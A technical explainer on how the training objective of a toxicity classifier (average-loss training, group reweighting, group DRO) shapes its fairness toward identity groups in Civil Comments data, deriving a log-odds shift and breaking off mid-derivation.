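# How the training objective of a toxicity classifier decides which kind of fairness it fails

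## Toxicity scores, identity labels and three kinds of unfairness

A toxicity classifier is a program that reads a comment and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Developers train it on comments that people have already rated, and they intend the score as a probability, so raters should judge about 80% of the comments that score 0.8 to be toxic. The word "toxic" has a fairly settled meaning in this field. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines it as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Perspective is a free scoring service from Jigsaw, a Google unit, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in research. The service ends on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition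 Period*. The classifiers that replace it can have the same weakness it is best known for.

That weakness shows up in comments that mention a group of people. Jigsaw slides hosted by Data Council list harmless sentences next to their toxicity scores. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" gets 0.82. A statement that being transgender is independent of sexual orientation gets 0.52, and a definition of a Muslim gets 0.46.

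How badly a classifier goes wrong here depends partly on its training objective, the quantity that training reduces. The standard method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss, or penalty for wrong scores, over all training comments. Reweighted ERM does the same but gives comments from small groups more weight. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss for whichever group has the highest loss. Whether one method is fairer than another depends on how a site uses the score.

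### Three uses of a score

A moderation team that can't review every comment can sort them by score and read from the top. Only the order matters for this, so the fairness question is whether harmless comments that mention an identity rank above toxic ones. The harm from a bad ranking depends on the site. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical site that reviews every comment before publishing it, highest score first. If the word "gay" inflates scores, moderators review and publish comments containing it early, and everyone else's comments wait longer. If the site publishes in batches, the same inflated scores may harm nobody. If it deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, the inflated scores prevent people from discussing gay life there.

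Sites can also use the score to hold or delete comments above a threshold, and then its exact value matters. The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* describes a real comment system with a default threshold of 0.8. A commenter whose text scores higher gets a warning and a chance to rewrite. If the second version is still above the threshold, the system keeps it off the page and sends it to a moderator, who sees the score. The film festival announcement, at 0.82, would trigger the warning. A site could also delete comments automatically, without a moderator, but Conversation AI, the Google team behind Perspective, advises against this because the models make too many errors.

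A threshold's fairness depends on calibration, meaning whether a score of 0.8 corresponds to the same probability of toxicity whichever identity a comment mentions. Suppose that comments scored around 0.8 are toxic 80% of the time when they mention no identity, but 50% of the time when they mention Muslims. A single threshold then applies different standards of evidence to the two groups of comments. Even when scores are well calibrated for both groups, a threshold can remove a larger share of one group's harmless comments because that group's scores are generally higher.

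A site can also let the classifier decide the cases where it is confident and send the rest to human moderators. Confidence usually means distance from 0.5, so the classifier decides a comment that scores 0.03 or 0.97, and a moderator reviews one that scores 0.55. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) tested this arrangement with a simulated moderator who could review only a limited number of comments. Sending the comments the classifier was least confident about worked better than sending the highest-scoring ones, across a variety of models and review capacities. For fairness, it matters whether abstaining in this way removes errors for every identity or mainly for comments that mention none. It can only remove errors that the classifier was unsure about, so a harmless comment about white people that scores 0.97 never reaches the moderator.

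A classifier can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. For example, squaring every score keeps the review queue in the same order, but a comment that scored 0.85 now scores 0.72 and falls below a threshold of 0.8.

### Civil Comments and its labels

Testing any of this requires comments that people have labeled for both toxicity and the identities they mention. The main source is Civil Comments, named after a commenting plugin used on about 50 English-language news sites from 2015 to 2017. When the plugin shut down, its makers released the comments as a public archive, according to the dataset documentation for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Jigsaw then paid crowd raters to label them.

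*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes how raters labelled each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". The published file gives the fraction of raters who found each comment toxic, and most experiments convert that fraction to a yes-or-no label with a threshold of 0.5. With this threshold, 8.00% of the 1,804,875 comments are toxic, and a comment that four raters in ten called toxic counts as benign. Raters did not see the comment that each one replied to, so a sarcastic reply may have a label that its original readers would have found odd.

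The raters labeled identity by answering questions such as which genders or races a comment refers to, choosing their answers from a list. This catches references that a keyword search would miss, such as "same-sex marriage". The comments that mention a given identity form its identity group, regardless of who wrote them. For example, the Muslim group includes an atheist's comment about mosques but not a Muslim's comment about parking.

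Only about 450,000 of the comments have identity labels. These are not a random sample, because Borkan and colleagues used earlier models to preselect some of them so that raters would see identity mentions often enough. The identity columns are blank for the rest, which matters for the main experiment below.

The share of toxic comments in a group is its base rate, and base rates differ widely. Borkan and colleagues report 13.68% for comments that mention women, 15.03% for men, 21.29% for transgender people, 22.77% for heterosexual people and 28.38% for homosexual people, compared with 8% for the whole collection. Some groups also have far fewer comments than others, with 2,499 that mention transgender people and 1,291 that mention heterosexual people, against 53,429 that mention women.

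Researchers still use Civil Comments, although online insults have changed since 2017. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) compares 56 language models on 2,000 prompts built from it, half mentioning Black people and half white people. The models answered a true-or-false question about whether each passage was toxic. Such answers are enough for removing comments, but a site can't use them to sort a queue or pick out the doubtful cases.

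### How an identity word becomes a sign of toxicity

Dixon and colleagues traced the mechanism in an earlier dataset of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's article discussion pages. Their first classifiers gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall.

Those two figures are enough to calculate the score a classifier would learn to give based on the word "gay" alone. In the held-out test data, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same proportion, Bayes' rule puts the chance that a comment containing "gay" is toxic at 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, or about 58%. A model that minimises average loss and uses only that word should therefore output 0.58 for every comment containing it. That score is right on average across those comments, but far too high for "I am a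 gay man".

The rest of the sentence should bring the score back down, and the neural networks that Dixon and colleagues used can take context into account, but they need examples to learn how. On the same assumption, the training data held roughly 640 comments with the word "gay", of which about 270 were benign. With so few benign comments, ignoring the context adds almost nothing to a model's training loss, so the model keeps using the shortcut.

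Which identities suffer depends on the collection. On Wikipedia's discussion pages the word "black" appeared in 0.7% of toxic comments and 0.6% of all comments, which implies a toxic share of about 11%, hardly above the average. Among the news comments, those that mention Black people have one of the highest base rates of any group. (The comparison is loose, since the Wikipedia count also includes black cats and black holes.)

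Dixon and colleagues' remedy was to add 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the over-represented terms. They assumed these passages were harmless, and 99.5% of the 1,000 such texts they checked were. Because toxic comments tend to be short, they added enough text for each term to match its proportion of toxic examples to the overall proportion at each comment length. They then tested the model on 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting identity terms into templates. The chance that a toxic template sentence outscored a benign one rose from 0.952 to 0.960, while the equivalent figure for ordinary comments barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959. A control model given 4,620 random passages instead fell to 0.946 on the templates, so the gain came from the balance of the new text rather than its quantity.

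Reweighted ERM and group DRO address the same imbalance without new text, by changing how much the existing comments count. They need a finer division than identity groups, usually training groups that each combine one identity with one label. For example, benign comments that mention Muslims form one training group, and toxic comments that mention Muslims form another. The shortcut causes errors in the benign group, and a method that grouped all comments mentioning Muslims together could not distinguish those errors from generally low accuracy.

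If raters call 28% of the comments about homosexuality toxic, then accurate scores for those comments must be higher on average than scores for the rest, and training should not erase that difference. The defect is that harmless comments get high scores because their words often appear in toxic comments. Much of the difficulty in judging the three objectives is telling this defect apart from a real difference in base rates.

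### The WILDS version

Much of the evidence on group DRO comes from CivilComments-WILDS, a repackaged form of the data. It is one of ten benchmark datasets in *WILDS* (2020), a collection for testing models on data that differ from their training data. CivilComments-WILDS keeps only the comments with identity labels and leaves out about 1.5 million without them. It has 269,038 comments for training, 45,180 for validation and 133,782 for testing. The data are split by news article, so comments on one article never appear in both the training and the test data.

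The benchmark uses eight identities, some of them merged to reach a workable size. Its LGBTQ group pools five of the original columns. Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and atheist mentions go into "other religions" along with the original catch-all column, which means that nobody can use this version to see how a classifier treats comments about Jews in particular. Mental illness was one of the identities in the original competition, and *WILDS* leaves it out for lack of data. The test set then looks like this, with base rates worked out from the published counts:

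| Identity mentioned | Benign comments | Toxic comments | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3,335 | 1,537 | 31.5% |
| White | 5,723 | 2,246 | 28.2% |
| LGBTQ | 3,210 | 1,216 | 27.5% |
| Muslim | 5,355 | 1,627 | 23.3% |
| Male | 12,092 | 2,203 | 15.4% |
| Other religions | 2,980 | 520 | 14.9% |
| Female | 14,179 | 2,270 | 13.8% |
| Christian | 12,101 | 1,260 | 9.4% |

A group's size and its base rate of toxicity vary separately. Comments that mention Christians are about as common as comments that mention men, but the comments about men are toxic much more often. Comments that mention white people are toxic at nearly the same rate as those that mention LGBTQ people, so high rates are not limited to minorities.

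*WILDS* combines eight identities with two labels to make 16 groups, and evaluates a classifier by its accuracy on the worst of them. The groups overlap, so a comment in the data that reads "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?" counts under both identities. A comment that mentions none of the eight identities belongs to no group. The original competition used a complicated combination of ranking measures, which *WILDS* dropped after discussion with the people who built the dataset. Worst-group accuracy is simple, but it counts errors at one fixed threshold, so it cannot show whether a score of 0.8 means the same for each identity.

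### The three-way comparison of May 2026

The direct comparison of ERM, reweighted ERM and group DRO on ranking, calibration and abstention together comes from one small study, published in May 2026. It split 200,000 comments from Civil Comments into 160,000 for training and 20,000 each for validation and testing. For each of the three objectives, the study trained a classifier for two passes through the training comments, using DistilBERT, a compact general-purpose language model that *WILDS* also uses for this task. It then applied several corrections to the trained models, including rescaling the scores and setting a separate threshold for each identity.

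*WILDS* lets a comment belong to several groups, but this study assigned each comment to only one. It checked the identities in order and stopped at the first match, so the question about bicycle licensing would count for either Black people or LGBT people, not both. The training groups therefore don't overlap, which makes the weights easy to compute, but a comment attacking two groups counts toward only one of them in training and testing.

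The study reports eight identities, whose groups in the test set contain only 83 to 566 comments each. The smallest are Jewish with 83, gay or lesbian with 129 and Black with 146. At the base rates above, the gay or lesbian group would contain about 37 toxic comments and the Black group about 46. If comments about Jews are toxic as often as those about the pooled "other religions" in *WILDS*, their group has about a dozen toxic comments. Any measure that relies on the toxic comments in such a small group can change considerably if the classifier scores two or three of them differently.

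The study used the bootstrap to estimate a margin of error for each measure. It drew 1,000 new samples from the test comments, with replacement, recomputed each measure on every sample and used the spread as the margin of error. This accounts for variation from which comments landed in the test set, but not for variation from training, where a different random start can produce a noticeably different model. *WILDS* trains each of its classifiers on this dataset five times for that reason.

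The other 18,217 test comments make up the background, the comparison group for every identity. The background is supposed to contain comments that mention no identity, but it probably consists mostly of comments that nobody checked for identity mentions.

The file format makes this easy to do by accident. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* shows that a comment without identity labels has a missing value in each identity column, and that a separate column records that zero raters looked at it. A program that tests whether a missing value is at least 0.5 will normally return false, as it would for a comment that ten raters had found free of identity mentions. A researcher has to filter on the number of raters to distinguish the two cases.

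The group sizes indicate that the study did not limit its sample to comments with identity labels. Borkan and colleagues count 10,997 comments about homosexuality among 1.8 million, so 20,000 comments drawn from the whole file should include about 122. The study has 129. If it had drawn only from comments with identity labels, it would have around 500. The total across all identities is also low, at 1,783 comments, or 9% of the test set. In *WILDS*, where every comment has identity labels, mentions of women alone make up 12%.

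TensorFlow's documentation lists identity labels for 405,130 of the 1,804,874 training comments, about 22%. At that rate, about 15,500 of the 20,000 test comments never went to an identity rater, and they make up about 85% of the background. Some of them certainly mention an identity. The number is unknown, but the share is probably not large, because the preselection for identity rating favoured comments likely to mention one.

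The mixing is more likely to make us underestimate unfairness than overestimate it. If the background contains harmless comments about gay people or Muslims with inflated scores, it resembles the identity groups more than it should, and the measured differences shrink. The mixing also affects training, because reweighted ERM and group DRO both rely on group labels. A benign comment about Muslims that no rater checked gets the weight of a background comment, so neither method can use it to correct the shortcut.

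## Average-loss training and reweighting by group

Missing identity labels don't affect ERM, because its objective never uses them. It looks for the model with the lowest average loss over the N training comments:

average loss = (1/N) × Σ loss(s, y)

Here s is the toxicity score, y is 1 for a toxic comment and 0 for a benign one, and the sum runs over all training comments. The three-way comparison in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, May 2026) uses cross-entropy, the usual loss. Cross-entropy is −log(s) for a toxic comment and −log(1 − s) for a benign one, with natural logarithms. A toxic comment has a loss of 0.11 at a score of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5 and 4.61 at 0.01.

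Suppose a text has probability p of being labeled toxic. If the model gives it the score s, the expected loss is −p log(s) − (1 − p) log(1 − s). Setting the derivative to zero gives p/s = (1 − p)/(1 − s), and the only solution is s = p. For a text with p = 0.30, the expected loss is 0.611 at a score of 0.30, 0.693 at 0.5, and 0.765 at 0.1. With unlimited data and enough flexibility to score each text separately, a model trained by ERM would therefore output the true probability of toxicity given the text.

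That probability refers to the yes-or-no label, not to the share of raters who object. With Surana's cut-off of 0.5, a comment that reliably bothers four raters in ten should score close to 0.

This ideal has no bias against any identity that readers can recognise from the text. Trained models don't reach it because the identity shortcut adds so little to the average loss. At the base rate given earlier, about 92 of Surana's 20,000 test comments are benign and mention gay or lesbian people. If a classifier scored all 92 at 0.58, the keyword-only score from the Wikipedia example, instead of 0.10, the average loss would rise by only 0.0035.

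### Equal weight for every training group

Reweighted ERM multiplies each comment's loss by a weight before averaging:

reweighted loss = (1/N) × Σ w × loss(s, y), with w = N / (G × n_g)

G is the number of training groups, and n_g is the size of the comment's group. The comments in each group have a combined weight of N/G, so without a cap on the weights, toxic comments about Jews would count as much in total as all the benign background comments.

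Individual weights therefore differ enormously. Surana's training set is eight times the size of the test set, so it should contain about 1,030 comments about gay or lesbian people, roughly 290 of them toxic and 740 benign. It should also contain about 134,000 benign background comments. One toxic comment about gay people then counts as much as 460 benign background comments. (The training groups may be somewhat smaller than this. The eight identity groups in the test set add up to 2,427 comments, but only 1,783 test comments lie outside the background, so Surana must have counted some of them under several identities when testing.)

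Surana capped the weights at 50 to keep rare groups from dominating training. There were at least 22 training groups, because the data included the eight reported identities, the background, and identities too small to report, such as Hindu and atheist. If there were exactly 22, the cap would apply to groups with fewer than 145 comments. Among the reported identities, it would probably affect only the toxic comments about Jews, which would number about 100.

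Unequal weights also make the results noisier. The standard formula for effective sample size divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. With these group sizes and the base rates given earlier, the result is roughly 10,000, so an average over Surana's 160,000 weighted comments is about as precise as one over 10,000 equally weighted comments.

### The log-odds shift

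The weights also change what the score means. Benign and toxic comments now have equal total weight within each identity and within the background, so half of each group's weight is on toxic comments, whatever the group's base rate. A model that minimises the reweighted loss learns probabilities that fit the weighted data, so its scores are miscalibrated on the real data.

The size of the error follows from the same calculation as before. Take a text that clearly mentions a particular identity and has a true probability p of being toxic. Call the weights for toxic and benign comments about that identity w1 and w0. The expected loss is now −w1 p log(s) − w0 (1 − p) log(1 − s), which is lowest when

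s/(1 − s) = (w1/w0) × p/(1 − p)

The weights are inversely proportional to group size, so w1/w0 is the number of benign comments divided by the number of toxic ones. If b is the identity's base rate, that ratio is (1 − b)/b. Taking logarithms gives

log(s/(1 − s)) = log(p/(1 − p)) + log((1 − b)/b)

The last term is the same for every comment about the identity, so it is a log-odds shift.

This result is well known for two classes without identity groups. *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers* (2026) credits the computer scientist Charles Elkan with the rule that weighting the positive class by w shifts the log-odds by log w. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (2022) applies the same kind of weighted loss to a pneumonia classifier and predicts how far each weight should push the scores from the true frequencies. The application to identity groups and toxicity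 is this report's own derivation and appears in neither paper.

With the base rates that Borkan and colleagues reported, the shifts are:

| Comments that mention | Base rate | Log-odds shift | A calibrated 0.30 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything (whole collection) | 8.00% | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Women | 13.68% | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| Men | 15.03% | 1.73 | 0.71 |
| Transgender people | 21.29% | 1.31 | 0.61 |
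| Heterosexual people | 22.77% | 1.22 | 0.59 |
| Homosexual people | 28.38% | 0.93 | 0.52 |

The 8% row approximates the background well, which makes up about 91% of Surana's data. Every shift is upward because toxic comments are a minority in every group. A comment exactly as likely to be toxic as the average comment about the same identity gets a score of 0.5.

Comments about homosexual people rise by 1.52 less than typical comments, so they move down the ranking. But scores no longer match probabilities, and different comments end up near 0.5, where a site would call in a moderator.

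Bayes' rule leads to the same formula. Weighting by label doesn't change which texts are common among toxic comments or among benign ones, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out about reweighting in general. The evidence in a text therefore stays the same, and only the starting odds change, from b/(1 − b) to 1. Researchers who work on recognising rare categories make the same adjustment after training. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) divides a model's probability for each category by that category's share of the training data, which gives the probability for a balanced collection.

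Only the ratio w1/w0 appears in the formula. *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022) has a matching result for squared loss, where incorrect weights cause no bias as long as their ratio is correct. Raising both of an identity's weights by the same factor therefore leaves its ideal scores unchanged, although it affects which mistakes a limited model corrects first. The cap of 50 changes the ratio. If about 15% of the comments about Jews are toxic and there are 22 training groups, the cap lowers the weight of the toxic comments from about 73 to 50 and leaves the weight of the benign ones at about 13. The shift falls from 1.74 to 1.36, and toxic comments make up about 40% of the group's total weight instead of half.

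The model sees only the text, so the derivation also assumes that the text reveals the identity. The unchecked comments in Surana's background weaken this assumption somewhat. Suppose that a fraction q of the comments with a certain kind of text have a recorded identity, independently of their toxicity. Then w1 and w0 become averages of the identity's weights and the background's weights, in the proportions q and 1 − q.

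The identity's weights are so much larger that they dominate these averages. For comments about gay people, the odds should rise by a factor of 2.52. The factor would be 2.57 if raters had recorded the identity in only half of those comments, and 2.95 if they had recorded it in one in ten, compared with 11.5 for the background. Missing labels therefore change the ideal shift little, though they leave fewer examples to learn from. The same arithmetic also affects ambiguous words. A comment about the White House could get nearly the shift for white people, even if raters would only occasionally record it as mentioning them.

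### Why trained networks depart from the ideal

Surana's reweighted model doesn't show the predicted shift. Under ERM, the benign comments that mention white people had a mean score of 0.214. At a base rate of 28%, the ideal shift would raise a comment with that score to about 0.41, but the mean fell to 0.129 under reweighting. However, 3.8% of these comments (about seven) scored above 0.99 under reweighting, while none did under ERM.

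An upward shift cannot lower a mean, and this one is also too small to explain the very high scores. It would raise a comment's score above 0.99 only if ERM had already scored the comment above 0.97, and ERM scored just 0.5% of these comments above 0.9. Reweighting pushed most of the scores towards 0 and a few towards 1.

Results are likely to depart from the derivation, partly because it assumes that the model has to compromise. If a model can't distinguish certain toxic and benign comments, it has to give them the same score, and the loss weights determine that score. A large network can often avoid this compromise by fitting each training comment individually, including its accidental details.

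Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested the effect of weights in that case. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 images, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number no longer had a clear relationship with the weights. For each of the 17 weightings, they took a majority vote over nine networks with different random starts. On a typical test image, 82% of the weightings gave the same label. Networks that shared a weighting and differed only in their random start agreed 78% of the time.

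Byrd and Lipton found the same fading in text when they trained BERT, the larger model from which DistilBERT derives, to detect paraphrases. But with the most extreme weights, the share of sentence pairs that BERT classified as paraphrases took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle, and developers usually train BERT for three or four.

The weights' influence fades only if the network can fit all its training labels. The weights still had little effect after Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in the image data, which matters for toxicity because many of its labels are debatable. Weights kept some influence when training included an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, or batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, didn't preserve their influence.

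Because a weight multiplies a loss, it has little effect once the network fits every comment. All the losses are then close to zero, and multiplying them by 50 changes little. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the log-odds of comments the network already classifies correctly. A shift of 0.93 hardly matters when the log-odds are 10 or 20.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a version of this for linear models. When a straight boundary can separate the two classes, weights affect how fast training approaches its final boundary but not where that boundary lies. If the classes overlap, the weights affect the solution by acting like a change to the model's constant term. The log-odds shift is such a change, so it should survive where the model can't fully separate toxic comments from benign ones.

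Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the negative result to weights that change during training, including those used in group DRO. They proved that, for linear models and very wide, fully connected neural networks trained with squared loss, reweighted training and ERM make almost the same predictions on new examples if they start from the same initial parameters. The proof assumes a small learning rate, weights that settle at positive values, and training that continues until the model fits the data.

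Their results for logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, are less complete. Linear models again reach the same boundary under both methods. For wide networks, Zhai and colleagues' proof requires an L2 penalty. If the penalty is weak enough that the network still fits the training data, its labels match those of a classifier trained without reweighting, at least wherever that classifier is confident enough.

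Weights make a lasting difference only if a penalty noticeably worsens the training fit. Zhai and colleagues showed this with a linear model, squared loss and six images of handwritten digits. ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same solution with a penalty strength of 0.1, but not with a strength of 10.

These theorems don't describe Surana's experiment closely. DistilBERT is not a fully connected network, and Surana trained it for two passes, far fewer than the 100 that BERT needed in Byrd and Lipton's test. Surana's reweighted and ERM models also gave very different scores, so the weights still had an effect.

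In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain why weights matter most early in training. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without weights, the network learned to distinguish the two common digits from each other by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With weights, it improved on all four digits together and had largely learned them by step 70.

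In their simplified mathematical model, how long a distinction takes to learn depends on how common the relevant examples are. When common classes are R times larger than rare ones, the last distinction takes √R times as long to learn as the first. With suitable weights, it takes at most √2 times as long, however large R is. Training reaches the same end point with or without the weights. The model uses squared loss and describes only the training data, but it fits the pattern that Byrd and Lipton observed. It suggests that reweighting may help a briefly trained toxicity classifier learn how people insult a rarely mentioned group, which ERM would learn late or not at all.

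### Memorising the heavily weighted comments

Short training doesn't fully protect against memorisation when some weights are very large. With 22 training groups, a toxic comment about gay people would have a weight of about 25. Over two passes, it would contribute as much to the training loss as an ordinary comment over 50 passes at the same score. A network can reduce that loss by learning what makes such comments toxic or by memorising these 290 comments.

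In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) showed that larger models tend towards the second solution. They used the same inverse-size weights to train networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Few of the blond people were men, so gender served as a shortcut. The smallest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. The largest networks made no training errors but misclassified more than 60% of the worst group in testing, because they had fitted the blond men in the training data without learning anything that helped with new ones.

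Sagawa and colleagues think larger models do worse on the rare groups because memorising a few exceptions is easier than giving up a shortcut that works for the rest of the data. Their simulations support this explanation, since larger models stopped doing worse on those groups when the researchers made all groups the same size or replaced the shortcut with noise.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test on toxicity data in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*. They trained BERT on CivilComments until its training loss was about 0.001, giving toxic comments 7.85 times the weight of benign ones to offset their rarity. Worst-group accuracy collapsed during training and ended up no better than without weights. They attribute this to the network learning the small, heavily weighted group too closely (overfitting). Stopping training at the right time appeared to prevent most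 of the drop.

Their weights depended only on whether a comment was toxic, and their tests covered only four groups, defined by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned any of the identities. Surana's weights also depend on the identity, so they put much more of the loss on small groups. This makes overfitting more likely for a given length of training, though Surana stopped training much earlier.

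Overfitting would explain Surana's extreme scores, because a network that has memorised its training comments becomes too confident about new ones. But the network may instead have learned a misleading pattern from the weighted data. A much higher loss on test comments than on similar, heavily weighted training comments would point to memorisation.

Weights can also be too small. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied the common practice of retraining only a network's last layer, where there are often only slightly more examples than parameters. For simple bell-shaped data and squared loss, they derived the weight that equalises the error rates of two classes. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per parameter, the rare class needs a weight of 7, but the usual inverse-frequency rule gives 4. With too few examples per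 parameter, no weight equalises the error rates. In experiments on photographs, smaller samples also needed larger weights.

*Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers* examines a similar shortfall in gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. It measures how much of the theoretical shift the trained models produce when weights reach the thousands. Nobody appears to have measured this for identity groups in a toxicity classifier, although doing so would only require plotting each comment's log-odds under reweighted ERM against its log-odds under ERM.

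Developers can also balance the groups by discarding comments from the larger ones. Byrd and Lipton found that this still affected their networks after the effect of weighting had faded. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference for linear models that separate their training data. The final boundary lies midway between the most extreme examples of each class. A larger group usually contains more extreme examples, which push the boundary towards the smaller group. Discarding data removes many of these examples, whereas weighting leaves them in place.

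For toxicity, full balancing would waste nearly all the training data. It would cut the toxic and benign comments for the background and each of Surana's eight identities to about 100 each, the number of toxic comments about Jews, leaving about 1,800 of the 160,000 training comments. On CivilComments, LaBonte and colleagues instead discarded benign comments until there were three for every toxic one, then sampled the two labels equally often during training. This compromise gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.6%, better than weighting, repeated sampling or full balancing alone.

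## Group DRO and its moving weights

Reweighted ERM fixes every group's weight before training, using only the group's size. But size is a poor guide to difficulty, because a small group may be easy to classify and a large one may contain many of the comments the model gets wrong. Group DRO adjusts the weights during training, according to the model's current loss on each group.

If L_g is the average loss over the comments in training group g, group DRO looks for the model with the lowest value of

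worst-group loss = max over g of L_g

If a model has average losses of 0.05, 0.22, 0.51 and 1.20 on four groups, its worst-group loss is 1.20, and improving the other three groups does not lower it.

The same objective follows if a site doesn't know what mix of comments it will receive and wants to prepare for the worst one. If a fraction q_g of the comments comes from each group g, the expected loss is Σ q_g × L_g. This weighted average can't exceed the largest L_g, so the worst mix consists entirely of comments from the group with the highest loss. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) makes this argument for medical data, where the combinations of tests that doctors order may change over time.

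### The algorithm, step by step

The algorithm comes from Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, an earlier paper than the one on larger models discussed above. It starts with a weight for each group and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick one of the training groups at random, with equal chances for all, and pick a random comment from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where the step size η controls how fast the weights move.
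3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change the model's parameters to reduce the loss on that comment, in proportion to the group's new weight.

Suppose there are only four training groups, which start with equal weights, and η is 0.5. That is far larger than the values Surana tried, but it makes the changes easy to see. Three steps might go like this:

| Comment picked | Score | Loss | Benign, background | Toxic, background | Benign, Muslims | Toxic, Muslims |
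|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Benign, mentions Muslims | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.378 | 0.207 |
| Toxic, background | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.195 | 0.252 | 0.357 | 0.195 |
| Benign, background | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.200 | 0.251 | 0.355 | 0.194 |

In the first step, the harmless comment about Muslims has a loss of 1.20, so its group's weight grows by a factor of exp(0.60) = 1.83, from 0.25 to 0.456. The weights now sum to 1.206, so dividing each by that total gives 0.378 for that group and 0.207 for each of the others.

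In the third step, the weight of the benign background comments rises slightly, although the model performs best on them. This happens because cross-entropy is never negative, so a group gains weight relative to the others every time the algorithm picks it. Hard groups end up with more weight only because they gain more per pick, so the weights compare groups fairly only if the algorithm picks all groups equally often.

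If two groups start with equal weights, then after T steps with m groups, the log of the ratio between their weights is about η × (T/m) × (the difference in their average losses). Even with a small step size of η = 0.01, a steady loss difference of 0.5 makes one group's weight about 94 times the other's after 20,000 steps with 22 groups. The extra weight normally reduces the loss on the harder group, so the weights stop moving once the groups that still have substantial weight have equal losses.

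*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) first sketches group DRO as a cruder method that finds the worst group at each step and trains only on that group. Sagawa and colleagues moved the weights gradually because an earlier algorithm, which picked the worst group each time, was sometimes unstable. For convex losses (explained below), they proved that the gap between their algorithm's worst-group loss and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps. Their bound also grows with the number of groups, m. *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka, 2022) improved the bound by a factor of about √m. Its algorithm picks each group with probability proportional to the group's current weight, and divides the loss in the weight update by that probability.

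### When fixed weights would give the same model

If the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, the moving weights only search for a good set of fixed weights. Convex means that a straight line between two points on the function's graph never runs below the graph. Sagawa and colleagues proved that for convex losses, some fixed set of weights makes the group DRO solution a minimiser of the weighted average loss. But finding those weights is as hard as solving the group DRO problem. Weighting each group by the inverse of its size generally gives the wrong weights if some groups are harder to classify than others.

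Neural networks have non-convex losses, and Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample for that case with two data points and one parameter. At the best compromise, the worse of the two losses is 0.6. Any fixed weights lead to a solution on one side of the compromise, where one point has a low loss and the other a loss of 1.0. Suppose the low loss is zero and both losses are 0.6 at the compromise. With equal weights, the average loss is 0.5 at either side solution and 0.6 at the compromise, so minimizing it leads to a side solution. Unequal weights only lower the weighted average at one of the side solutions.

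### The log-odds shift under group DRO

The derivation of the log-odds shift for reweighted ERM assumed a model flexible enough to score each text separately. Cross-entropy is convex in the log-odds of each score, so the result about fixed weights applies to this idealised model. The derivation of the log-odds shift therefore also works for group DRO once its weights have settled.

All it needs is the weight of a single comment. As *Contextures* (2025) sets out, this is the group's weight divided by the group's size, q_g/n_g. Let q1 and q0 be the weights of the toxic and benign comments about one identity, and let b be the identity's base rate. The ratio of the weights for single comments is then (q1/q0) × (1 − b)/b, which gives

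log-odds shift = log((1 − b)/b) + log(q1/q0)

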